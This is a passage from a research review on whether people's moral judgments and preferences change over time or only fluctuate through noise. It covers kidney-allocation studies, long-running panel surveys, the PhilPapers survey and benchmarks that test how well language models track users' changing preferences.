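Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions, including 132 who completed all five. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and again six pairs appeared twice in every session.

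The researchers chose these six pairs to vary in difficulty. In one of the easiest, Patient A would gain five more years of life than Patient B, but Patient B had the advantage on the other seven features. In one of the hardest, each patient had four advantages. Patient A had waited longer, could work more hours, had no criminal convictions and was of normal weight, while Patient B had more dependents, would gain more years, did not drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

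On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often on the harder pairs. Someone who completed three sessions saw each pair six times, and would have departed from their usual answer about 34% of the time if they had answered by tossing a coin. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to random answering.

To measure model instability, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each session and gave every two sessions of the same person the score

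(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The scores fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. A person with fixed preferences but noisy answers would show no such trend, so this is some evidence that people's preferences changed. But the time between sessions accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the ranked scores.

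The researchers then divided people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of sessions | People | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, and fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, but fewer over time |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most throughout, with changing weights |

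Splitting participants at the median classifies half of them as unstable, however stable everyone is. The score for models also sums the agreement between consecutive sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted for dropout, someone who completed three sessions would have fewer terms to add than someone who completed five, and would look less stable for that reason alone.

Keswani and colleagues report that, among people who were unstable on both measures, weights shifted strongly over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between the shift and the session number. But they defined the shift as a running total of squared changes, which can only grow. Even someone whose true weights never changed would show an upward trend, because estimates from 60 answers differ a little each time.

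### Whether the errors come from change or from noise

Keswani and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict each person's choices. A Bradley–Terry model that scored patients with a small neural network had an error rate 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was 0.05 for GPT-2, a small 2019 language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, though its error rate was higher for every group.

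Noise alone could produce a difference of 0.16. Suppose two people have weights that never change, but one picks the patient she scores higher 90% of the time and the other does so 74% of the time. A model with exactly the right weights for each person would still be wrong about 10% of the first person's choices and 26% of the second's. The second person would also contradict herself more on repeated pairs, and models fitted to each of her sessions would be less accurate because her answers are noisier. Both measures would classify her as unstable even though her weights stayed the same.

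The link that Keswani and colleagues found between instability and difficulty is open to the same objection. They argue that instability is not just random noise, because people changed their answers more on pairs they found difficult. But they inferred difficulty from a small gap between the fitted scores instead of asking people about it. In a Bradley–Terry model, noisy choices lead to smaller fitted weights and so to smaller gaps, which would make noisy people appear to find every pair difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found that choices between closely scored options were less stable. Even then, as we have seen, fixed preferences would give the same result.

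How prediction errors changed over time is better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later sessions. If a person's weights and noise level were fixed, the error rate would not depend on how much time had passed. Among people who were unstable on both measures, the error rate rose significantly with time when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but not quite significantly when it was trained on the second (p = 0.06).

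The researchers' more detailed regressions make the contrast between groups less clear. For people who were stable on both measures, errors also rose significantly after training on any of the first three sessions. After training on the second session, errors rose faster for these people than for the least stable group.

Rising errors could also mean that people got bored and answered more carelessly in later sessions. Training a model on the last session and testing it on earlier ones would help distinguish the two explanations. If people's weights had drifted, errors would increase with the time between the training and test sessions, whichever came first. If people had become careless, the model trained on the last session would predict their careful early answers better than their later ones.

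The sample and study design could also have affected the size of these results. Fewer than a third of those who started are in the analysis, and people who return for a third session may be more conscientious, and so more consistent, than people who don't. Unlike doctors and patients, none of them had to live with the consequences of their choices. Even those who completed all five sessions took only about eight days, which left little time to reconsider. By comparison, a study of everyday preferences lasted 13 weeks, and some surveys follow people for years.

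### Taking shortcuts or forming a view

People who gave stable answers used fewer features as the sessions went on. By the end, someone might have been choosing almost entirely by the number of dependents. Keswani and colleagues offer two interpretations. Participants may have tired and saved effort by looking only at the feature they cared about most, in which case a system should learn from their earlier, fuller deliberation. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices, in which case their later answers are the better guide. The researchers say the choices alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

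In the study's survey, people who completed all five sessions reported how much each feature had influenced them. Among those with stable answers, these reports matched the fitted models less well than among the others, apparently because they still named many features as important while using only a few. Someone who had concluded that only dependents matter would presumably say so, so the mismatch is slight evidence that they were using shortcuts. But the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.05), and the stable groups' rankings of the features matched their choices about as well as other people's did.

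The timing of the change could provide stronger evidence of whether people were tired or had formed a view. Fatigue should build up over the 22 minutes of a typical session and wear off in the two days before the next, while a newly formed view should last until then. If people went back to using many features at the beginning of each session and dropped most of them by the end, they were probably tired. If they began the third session with the same simple rule they had used at the end of the second, they may have formed a view or remembered a convenient shortcut.

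Keswani and colleagues suggest that some people who used many features throughout may not have formed a view yet, so a system should keep asking them. Others may prefer to weigh everything afresh each time, and a system could follow their current preferences while pointing out where their answers conflict.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Researchers have found similar instability outside kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave participants six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. In one, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five people. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should kill the one person, then rated the same dilemmas again 6–8 days later with the characters' names changed.

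The 288 people in the analysis changed their rating 49% of the time. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. This figure ranged from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for one about diverting poisonous gas. Almost half (46%) never crossed the midpoint on any dilemma. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues. Correlations for other moral questionnaires range from 0.44 to 0.82. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) also compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral principles and found responses to both similarly stable, so the strangeness of the dilemmas does not seem to cause the instability.

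Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then tested whether people had changed their ratings for reasons. They expected a reasoned change to last, so they brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. People whose ratings had crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first and second rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again. The researchers concluded that the changes did not generally persist.

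If people's answers changed only through noise, half of all changes should reverse in the next round. Suppose someone says "should" with a fixed probability p each time. The chance that their first two answers differ is 2p(1 − p), and the chance that they change and then change back is p(1 − p), which is half as large. This ratio is the same for every p, so it holds however much p varies between people.

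The odds that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report imply, very roughly, that a third of the people who had crossed the midpoint crossed it again, while about 9% of the others crossed it. If every earlier crossing had been a lasting revision, far fewer than a third would have crossed again, and if every one had been noise, half would have. The result therefore suggests a mixture of the two. The true share who crossed again may be higher than a third, because the analysis adjusted for differences between people and between dilemmas.

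Their other tests also gave little support to the idea that people changed their ratings for reasons. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who changed. After the third round, 16.2% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma by thinking about it or discussing it. These participants made 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two rounds, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Either people remember such changes badly or the question was too broad, since it did not ask about each dilemma separately. An assistant that asked its user every two weeks whether they had changed their mind would learn very little.

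### Predicting what people conclude after thinking

If quick answers are noisy, a system might do better to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt at this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Considered answers take a long time to collect, so they hoped to train a model on many fast answers and a few slow ones. More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgments of the probability that a statement was true.

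Some statements required estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Volunteers answered these within 15 seconds, could revise their answer over the next minute, and then had three more minutes to give a final one. Other statements were claims by American politicians, which volunteers could research online for several minutes. With more time, people who started near 50% tended to become more confident in one direction or the other, and those who were confident at first changed less.

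Evans and colleagues scored each prediction by its squared difference from the person's slow answer. The table shows the average error, where lower is better.

| Method | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, trained with all the slow answers available | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, trained with about 3% of the slow answers | 0.112 | 0.127 |

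Removing nearly all the slow answers from the training data made the predictions only modestly worse, which is encouraging for the basic idea. But Evans and colleagues consider their data unsuitable for testing it, partly because the fast and slow answers were too similar. They also could not distinguish real differences between people from noise, and the model with the lowest errors ignored who was answering. It predicted what people in general would conclude about a statement, but a personal assistant would need to predict its own user's conclusions.

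Current language models could probably do much better on these statements by identifying which are true. Evans and colleagues tested a method that was given the truth of each statement and predicted the average answer for true or false statements accordingly. Its error was about 0.11 on both tasks. Models have no such advantage on a question such as who should get a kidney, because nobody has a list of correct answers. The researchers note that slow judgments need not be about facts, and suggest recording the steps people take while they think. For a moral question, those steps might show which considerations a person had not yet reached when giving the fast answer.

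### Separating revision from noise

Repeated choices can show how inconsistent a person is, and whether the inconsistency grows with time. To measure that growth, a researcher needs to know how often people change their answers when they have had no time to reconsider. Suppose people contradict themselves on 15% of pairs repeated within a session and on 20% of pairs repeated a week apart. The first figure is mostly noise, and the extra five percentage points must come from something that differs between the weeks, such as mood, context or a change of view. Both kidney studies repeated pairs within and between sessions, but neither paper reports this comparison.

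Some apparent noise comes from forcing people to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes hesitation as pervasive in kidney dilemmas, even in controlled experiments, but participants in the two kidney studies had to pick one patient. Allowing them to answer "undecided" would let researchers distinguish people who have no view from people who hold opposite views on different days.

It would also help to ask people how confident they are, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend, and whether they see the question as a moral one. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found in five studies of 19 topics that people's attitudes were more stable when they considered them moral, even after accounting for how certain they were. A confident reversal on a question someone considers deeply moral is therefore more surprising than a hesitant one, and a better reason to ask what caused the change.

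The best time to ask for reasons is probably when the answer changes. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which participants compared pairs of patients and discussed how to allocate kidneys. A survey could do something similar on a small scale by showing people two of their own conflicting answers, without saying which came first, and asking which they stand by and why. If most chose the later answer, that would be evidence that they had changed their minds. If they chose the earlier and later answers equally often, the change was more likely noise. But people may invent a reason on the spot, so the researcher should ask again a week later to see whether they stand by the same answer.

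An experiment could avoid relying on what people say about themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving participants arguments against their own judgments between rounds. If a researcher gave the arguments to a randomly chosen half, both halves would be equally prone to noise, tiredness and boredom with the survey, so any extra changes in the half that received the arguments would be due to them. A later round without arguments would show how many of those changes lasted. But a misleading argument could also cause lasting changes, so counting them would not show whether the argument was good.

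## Panel surveys of political and philosophical opinions

Panel surveys ask the same people the same questions several times, usually a year or more apart, which gives respondents time to rethink their opinions. Some have followed their members for decades. Nobody controls what respondents read or experience between interviews, so these surveys rarely show why an answer changed. But they can show whether the change lasted, which matters for predicting the next answer.

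### Whether survey answers express opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers express no real attitude. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, place him among scholars who think that people lack the mental tools to keep consistent beliefs on social and political issues. On this view, people asked about foreign aid make up an answer from what they have heard opinion leaders say, and they may make up a different one two years later. There would then be no underlying preference for a model to infer from their answers.

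Other researchers reply that unstable answers reflect poor measurement. Someone may have a firm view of foreign aid but misunderstand the question, or find that none of the options fits. One remedy is to average the answers to several questions on the same subject, so that the errors partly cancel. If half of the variation in answers to one question comes from lasting differences between people and half from random error, answers two years apart will have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging four such questions cuts the variation due to error to a quarter and raises the correlation to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 0.8.

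Kiley and Vaisey averaged questions in this way on abortion, gender roles and other topics, and found the averages more consistent than the single questions. This doesn't refute Converse, because averaging four questions would also raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 if half of the respondents had firm opinions and the other half answered at random. The random answers would average out to near the middle.

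Americans gave consistent answers from one interview to the next on some obscure policy questions as well as on famous ones, which suggests that they have more real opinions than Converse's account implies. But their answers about racial stereotypes had almost no consistency, so he may have been right about some subjects.

### Two models of a changing answer

Kiley and Vaisey compare two simple models of how a person arrives at an answer. The first is active updating:

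answer now = previous answer + change

The change lasts, because the next answer starts from this one. The second is settled dispositions:

answer now = personal baseline + disturbance

Here the disturbance passes, and the next answer starts again from the same baseline.

Suppose someone rates their support for a policy from 1 to 5 and answers 3, 3, 3 and then 5. The active updating model predicts 5 next time, because the latest answer already reflects whatever still matters from the earlier ones. The settled dispositions model predicts 3.5, the average of all four, because each answer is an equally good measure of the person's baseline.

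Active updating includes any lasting change of opinion, whether it came from a careful argument, a new circle of friends or a slogan, so it doesn't require any thought. People with settled dispositions can still give varying answers, because the disturbances can be large. An ideal Bayesian who reported her credences accurately would fit the active updating model, because her present credence is the best forecast of her future one.

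### What a third interview adds

Two interviews can't separate the models. If someone answers 3 and then 5, she may have moved to 5 for good, or one of the two answers may have been unusual for her. A third interview helps because the models disagree about how useful the first answer still is. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fit the equation

predicted third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

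where φ is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent answer. Under settled dispositions both answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. Under active updating, if people report their views accurately, φ is 1. The number β measures consistency, and is close to 0 when people's earlier answers say almost nothing about their later ones. The constant α absorbs any shift that everyone makes together, so φ cannot detect such a shift.

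Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of these people (roughly 129) should have kept their new answer at the third interview, for the same reason that half of all purely noisy changes in the moral dilemmas should have reversed. In fact, 147 kept it.

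Kiley and Vaisey count the difference, about 18 people, as those whose change lasted. This seems to be about half the correct number. If L people changed for good and the rest split evenly, then L + (257 − L) / 2 = 147, so L = 37. That is 1.6% of the sample, whereas they report less than 1%. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3%, so lasting change on this question was rare by either calculation.

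### Four years of American answers

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey ran three panels, interviewing the people in each one three times over four years. On 75 of the questions, about 40%, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of active updating. On most of the others, φ was only slightly above 0.5. By their count, on most questions fewer than 1% of respondents made a lasting change, and on no question did more than 5%. Even if these figures are doubled, as the abortion example suggests they should be, most adults made no lasting change on any given question.

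A question about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had the highest φ. In the panel from 2008 to 2012, φ was 0.95, because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second interviews. In the panel from 2010 to 2014, when Obama was in office throughout, φ was 0.57. The same question can refer to a different president in a later interview, so a high φ need not mean that anyone revised a political principle.

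Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the same 183 questions in another way. Answers four years apart should be as similar as answers two years apart if people have fixed baselines, but less similar if their changes last and accumulate. Vaisey and Kiley fitted structural equation models, which use a few underlying quantities to approximate the averages, spread and correlations of all three sets of answers. Fitting each panel separately gave 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled model, with fixed baselines, fitted best in 71% of these and the updating model, with lasting changes, in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

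Only the three questions about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun in the home favoured updating in all three panels. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until somebody gets rid of it.

Both methods compare models with a score that penalises complexity, so they can favour a model with no lasting change even when opinions have changed slightly for good. Suppose everyone's real opinion moves permanently up or down between interviews by about 0.14 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical difference between people. If temporary noise is five times as large, φ comes out at 0.51, which a survey of two thousand people could not distinguish from 0.5. The analyst would classify the question as settled even though every respondent had been updating. Over twenty years, these moves would add up to about 0.45 standard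 deviations.

### Panels that run for decades

Longer panels find more lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 measures of attitudes and values from six long-running panels in five countries. Its model fits a straight line to each person's answers over time, with its own starting level and slope. If someone answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, the settled dispositions model predicts 3.5 next, the active updating model predicts 5, and a straight line predicts 6. But Lersch's model pulls each person's line towards the average line, because a few answers are weak evidence of a trend.

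Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that Lersch's panels ran for 3 to 36 years. His model did best on 297 of the 428 measures, and the settled dispositions model did best on 112. The active updating model did best on none, perhaps because it treats every change as lasting and people's answers contain a lot of temporary noise. Lersch concluded that people do change in lasting ways as they move through life. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

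Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree less than it seems. One side had emphasised that lasting change is rare or small, and the other that it exists on most questions, and both can be true. They therefore measured how much lasting change there was, using 609 questions from seven surveys in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. They fitted straight lines as Lersch had, and calculated

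ω = variation from change within people / (variation from change within people + variation from stable differences between people)

If stable differences account for 62% of all the variation in answers, lasting change for 6%, and passing fluctuation for the rest, ω is 6 / 68, or 0.09.

Those figures are typical. The median ω was 0.094, and the highest was 0.26. Nearly every question showed some lasting change, but on average temporary fluctuations accounted for more than four times as much variation. So if a person's new answer differs sharply from what a model fitted to their earlier answers predicts, the difference is much more likely to be noise than part of a trend.

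A low ω doesn't show that people formed their views in childhood. If a man became a socialist at 40 and joined the panel at 50, his conversion counts as a stable difference between him and other people. The measure also doesn't distinguish between many people changing a little and a few changing a lot. Because it assumes that change is linear, it counts a lasting change that later reverses as fluctuation.

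Questions that had run for longer tended to have a lower ω, even though people have more time to change in a longer panel. But when Edelmann and colleagues removed the final interview from the same questions, ω usually fell. For a given question, then, a longer panel usually finds more change, but the questions that surveys keep for decades apparently concern opinions that are more stable. A model that treats someone's answers as settled may therefore work well over four years but poorly over twenty.

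### Where and when change lasts

Gay rights was the clearest case of lasting change in the American panels. All six questions on the subject showed active updating, in years when leading Democrats, and some Republicans, came out in favour of gay marriage. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but the evidence of active updating was weak. Kiley and Vaisey attribute that rise mainly to cohort replacement, in which younger people with different views replace older people who die. The 2024 paper *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* covers the same contrast, and its title states its finding.

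Lasting change was also more common when something external helped to maintain it. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect them to keep coming. Party allegiance showed more lasting change at all ages than any other political question, while whether people called themselves liberal or conservative was stable after age 30. People seem more likely to change party to suit their outlook than to change their outlook to suit their party. Most questions about gender, family, race and civil liberties showed no updating.

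Only 22 of the 108 questions with some updating showed a reasonably consistent difference between younger and older adults. Younger adults updated more on 14 of these. For example, lasting change in views on whether others can be trusted disappeared after age 30. Older adults updated more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not seriously consider until their own parents are old.

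Basic values may keep changing for longer. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed a national sample for 11 years and found that people who joined before their fifties moved towards more socially focused values, which then seemed to stabilise. Lersch found that change varied more from person to person in younger generations. A developer therefore can't assume that the values of every user over 30 have stopped changing.

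### Philosophers eleven years apart

Unlike most survey respondents, professional philosophers have studied the questions they are asked, and nobody can look up the right answers. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey of philosophers in 2009 and 2020, asking 30 of the same questions both times. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 337 people who answered both surveys.

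PhilPeople, the website that hosts the comparison, measures change by "swing", which is the change in an answer's percentage minus the average change for all answers to that question. Subtracting the average is necessary because the 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several answers, which reduced support for most single answers. The table gives the percentages of the same people who favoured each view. It includes seven of the largest swings and, in the last two rows, two smaller ones.

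| View | 2009 | 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One should not divert a trolley to kill one person instead of five | 6.2 | 10.7 | +5.9 |
| The standard for "knowing" something is the same in every context | 31.5 | 22.8 | −5.4 |
| Some non-classical logic is correct | 13.6 | 15.1 | +4.8 |
| Virtue ethics, which starts from good character | 16.0 | 18.7 | +4.4 |
| Moral judgments do not express beliefs | 16.6 | 18.7 | +4.2 |
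| Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results | 29.4 | 23.7 | −4.0 |
| Nobody has free will | 14.8 | 9.5 | −4.0 |
| Moral realism, which holds that there are moral facts | 54.9 | 56.4 | +2.2 |
| God exists | 10.1 | 10.7 | +1.0 |

Most swings were below two percentage points, and Bourget and Chalmers take this as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But a swing is a net figure, so it gives only the minimum number of people who changed their answers. The percentages correspond to 34 theists in 2009 and 36 in 2020. Two philosophers may have become theists, or twenty may have abandoned theism while twenty-two others adopted it. On the trolley question, 252 people would have diverted the trolley in 2009 and 227 in 2020, so at least 25 of the 337 gave a different answer.

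Even the largest swing, on the trolley problem, may not reflect a change of view. The 2020 survey added the footbridge case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a man to his death. Among everyone who gave a definite answer in 2020, 77.5% of those who saw the footbridge case first would divert the trolley, compared with 89.2% of those who saw the trolley case first. Among returning philosophers who gave a definite answer, the share who would divert it fell from 92% to 86%. The order effect alone would produce a drop of about that size if half of them saw the footbridge case first.

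With only two dates, the survey also can't distinguish lasting changes of opinion from temporary ones. A philosopher torn between consequentialism and virtue ethics might have given either answer in either year.

Opinion in a profession can shift even if its members don't change their minds. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling any motive to avoid it. Between 2009 and 2020, the share who think this is possible rose from 29.8% to 33.2% in comparable departments, while the share who think it is impossible fell from 34.9% to 29.6%. Among the people who answered both times, the two camps were exactly equal in size in both years. New arrivals seem to have made most of the difference, much as they did with marijuana. A developer who used the trend in the field to predict an individual philosopher's next answer would have been wrong here.

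### When to trust the latest answer

For most survey questions, the average of a person's past answers is a better guide than the latest one, at least over a few years. If someone answers 3 three times and then 5, their average is 3.5. On the abortion question, about 37 of the 257 changes (14%) were lasting. If a model uses this as a rough estimate of the chance of active updating, meaning a lasting change of opinion, it should predict 0.14 × 5 + 0.86 × 3.5, or about 3.7. A forgetting factor, which gives older answers less weight, similarly gives a prediction between the average and the latest answer.

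The prediction should also give some weight to other people's answers. Suppose the average respondent answers 3, and one person has answered 3 and then 5. With φ at 0.55, the weighted average of her own answers is 4.1. If β is 0.65, the prediction moves 65% of the way from the general average to her own, which gives 3.7. For confidence in the executive branch in the panel from 2006 to 2010, β was 0.10, so the prediction would stay close to 3 whichever of her answers got more weight.

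The latest answer deserves more trust when the thing being judged has changed, as when a new president takes office. The same is true if the person has made a public commitment, such as joining a church or a party, or if public debate on the subject has shifted sharply. A repeated answer is better evidence than a single one. After 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, the overall average of 4 would be a poor prediction, because three large disturbances in a row in the same direction are unlikely. Ana's choices follow this pattern, with long runs before and after her change.

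However, people who repeat a new answer have not always changed their minds. Of the 147 people who kept their new answer on abortion, the estimate above implies that only about 37 had changed for good. For many of the others, the first answer was probably the unusual one. A model should rely on their latest answer but should not record a change of mind.

These rates also describe whole populations. A φ of 0.55 may come from a large majority with fixed baselines and a small minority who changed completely, in which case a weight of 0.55 would be wrong for both groups. An assistant that knows its user has spent months reading and arguing about a question has better evidence than a national average, and should expect that user's new answer to last longer than most.

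### Why a stable answer does not show a closed mind

Vaisey and Kiley warn that people with settled opinions may still be able to update them if circumstances change. Many adults who kept their views on other subjects changed them on gay marriage. Stable answers in these surveys therefore don't show that most adults are dogmatists. On most topics, people may usually go several years without hearing any new reasons to revise their views.

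People who have already considered a lot of evidence should also change their views less in response to new evidence. Suppose two people estimate how often studies find signs of suffering in chickens, each using the share of positive results among the studies they have read. A newcomer has read ten studies, of which seven were positive, and a veteran has read 200, of which 140 were positive, so both estimate 70%. Both then read ten more studies, of which only two are positive. The newcomer's estimate falls to 9 / 20, or 45%, and the veteran's to 142 / 210, or 68%. If an interviewer asks whether most studies find signs of suffering, the newcomer switches from yes to no and the veteran doesn't, even though both used the same rule.

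Crude answer options also hide change. Someone whose credence in a claim rises from 0.55 to 0.9 may tick "agree" both times. Edelmann and colleagues found that questions with more answer options showed more lasting change, as one would expect if many real changes are too small to register on a coarse scale.

They also found that, on more than 80% of the 183 General Social Survey questions, lasting change explained less of the variation among American college graduates than among non-graduates. Graduates may be less open to new information, or they may have encountered the main considerations earlier in life than non-graduates did. The two groups also differ in age and class, which could produce the gap without any effect of education.

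The same uncertainty applies to philosophers. A philosopher who was a consequentialist in both 2009 and 2020 may have ignored every objection, or may have spent the intervening years answering them. To find out which, a researcher would need to present a strong argument that the philosopher had not heard, and such an argument could be hard to find on questions as old as free will.

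## Tests of language models that predict changing people

Surveys rarely record what happened to people between interviews. Someone who talks to an AI assistant every day leaves a fuller record, which may include a new job, a divorce or an argument that changed their mind. A language model can process all of it, so it might detect a change that an average of past answers would not show. Researchers have begun to test whether models detect such changes, often with simulated people.

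### How often life events change everyday preferences

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed tests, starts from a survey that questioned 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they liked spicy food or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

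Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this standard. The share would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four.

Some of these moves must be noise. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points for no reason, about 18% of events would meet the standard even if events never changed anyone's preferences. The dataset also covers events that participants cancelled or postponed, which Li and colleagues left out of their estimate. If large moves were nearly as common after those, the events that did take place probably didn't cause the moves.

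The participants were also unusual, in that about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. They had planned the events, so the 17.5% figure is weak evidence about shocks such as illness or redundancy.

### Simulated users with known preferences

In real conversations, nobody knows exactly what a user wants or when it changed, so nobody can score an assistant's guesses. Li and colleagues therefore use a program to decide what an imaginary user wants at each point over six months, and language models then write the conversations such a user might have. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, which is close to the rate in people. When a change is due, a language model invents an event that could plausibly cause it and gives two to five linked preferences new values. The user tells the assistant about the event but not the new preferences,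 though later conversations may reveal them.

In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia has just had a break-up and likes to be comforted with stories. Over the next two months, her restaurant burns down and she wins a heritage award, and the program switches her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The model has to choose the best of five replies. One tells a story, one gives a three-step plan, and three suit preferences she has never had.

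The story is among the options to help distinguish forgetting from failing to update. A model that remembered what the woman liked in September but missed the change would choose the story often, whereas a model that had forgotten her entirely would have no special reason to choose it.

The benchmark, or standard test, has 4,245 questions about 360 users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. A typical history has about 4,300 messages. Roughly three-quarters of the conversations are meant to be emotional support, storytelling or romance, so many of the preferences concern how the assistant should talk, and few resemble Ana's views on animal welfare.

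Li and colleagues also describe PersonaMem and STALE, two related benchmarks. PersonaMem follows users whose profiles change over many sessions. In its second version, models scored lower on changing preferences than on fixed ones. STALE gives a model a new fact that implicitly makes an old one obsolete. It then checks whether the model notices the change, resists a question that assumes the old fact, and acts on the new one. Neither benchmark offers the user's old preference as an answer option.

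### What the models got wrong

Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The average was 26.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The models correctly identified 25.1% of changed preferences and 27.9% of unchanged ones.

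That last difference is small. A model that remembered preferences well but failed to update them would do well on unchanged preferences and badly on changed ones. These models did badly on both, so most of their errors must have some other cause.

The evidence that models favour outdated answers also comes almost entirely from one part of the benchmark. Three language models wrote the conversations, and the results differ depending on which model wrote the conversation.

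| Model that wrote the conversations | Questions | Outdated answer's share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% |

On more than three-quarters of the questions, the models chose the outdated answer about as often as any other wrong one. Rewriting the o3 conversations so that users only hinted at their preferences raised the share to 58.8%. But rewriting them so that users stated their preferences plainly also raised it, to 49.7%, so the rewriting itself may explain part of the increase.

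The way Li and colleagues selected questions lowers the scores. They showed 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from the replies alone. But a model that resembles those five will tend to choose the same wrong answers, so it can score below the 20% expected from guessing even if it is no worse than a guesser at tracking people. Ten of the 25 models did score below 20%. When they required only three of the five models to get a question wrong, the average score rose by 11.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The 52.8% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often an assistant would satisfy its users.

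The filter also favours questions with a faulty answer key, because models tend to be marked wrong on those. If 5% of the candidates had a faulty key and a third of those passed the filter, they would make up about 18% of the final benchmark. Li and colleagues checked the key by giving three annotators the old preference, the user's account of the event and five possible preferences. On 60 sampled questions, at least two annotators chose the key's answer 86.7% of the time, and all three did so 70% of the time. So the key is doubtful for perhaps one question in seven. Faulty keys can't explain the low scores, because the 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the questions where all three annotators agreed with the key.

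Many assistants search a long history for relevant passages instead of reading all of it, and this lowered scores. On questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and between 40% and 43% with four search methods. The searches looked for passages similar to the question, so they could miss the life event that changed the preference. Someone describing a fire at her restaurant, for example, doesn't mention how she likes to be encouraged. One standard method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

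Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on a sample of 200 questions. The models scored 28.5% and 63.5% with the full history. They did no better with only the relevant conversations, scoring 27.0% and 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the models fail to infer a change even when given all the evidence.

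This seems right for GPT-6 Astra, because an irrelevant sentence in the same place, about clearing out an email inbox, made no difference to its score. But the irrelevant sentence raised Gemini 4's score by 4.6 points, so nearly half of its gain may have had nothing to do with the stated preference. GPT-6 Astra still chose the wrong reply half the time after the user had said what they wanted, even though it correctly named the preference behind 82% of the replies when shown them one at a time. It may have chosen the reply that seemed most useful in the situation over the one in the user's preferred style.

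### When keeping the old preference is reasonable

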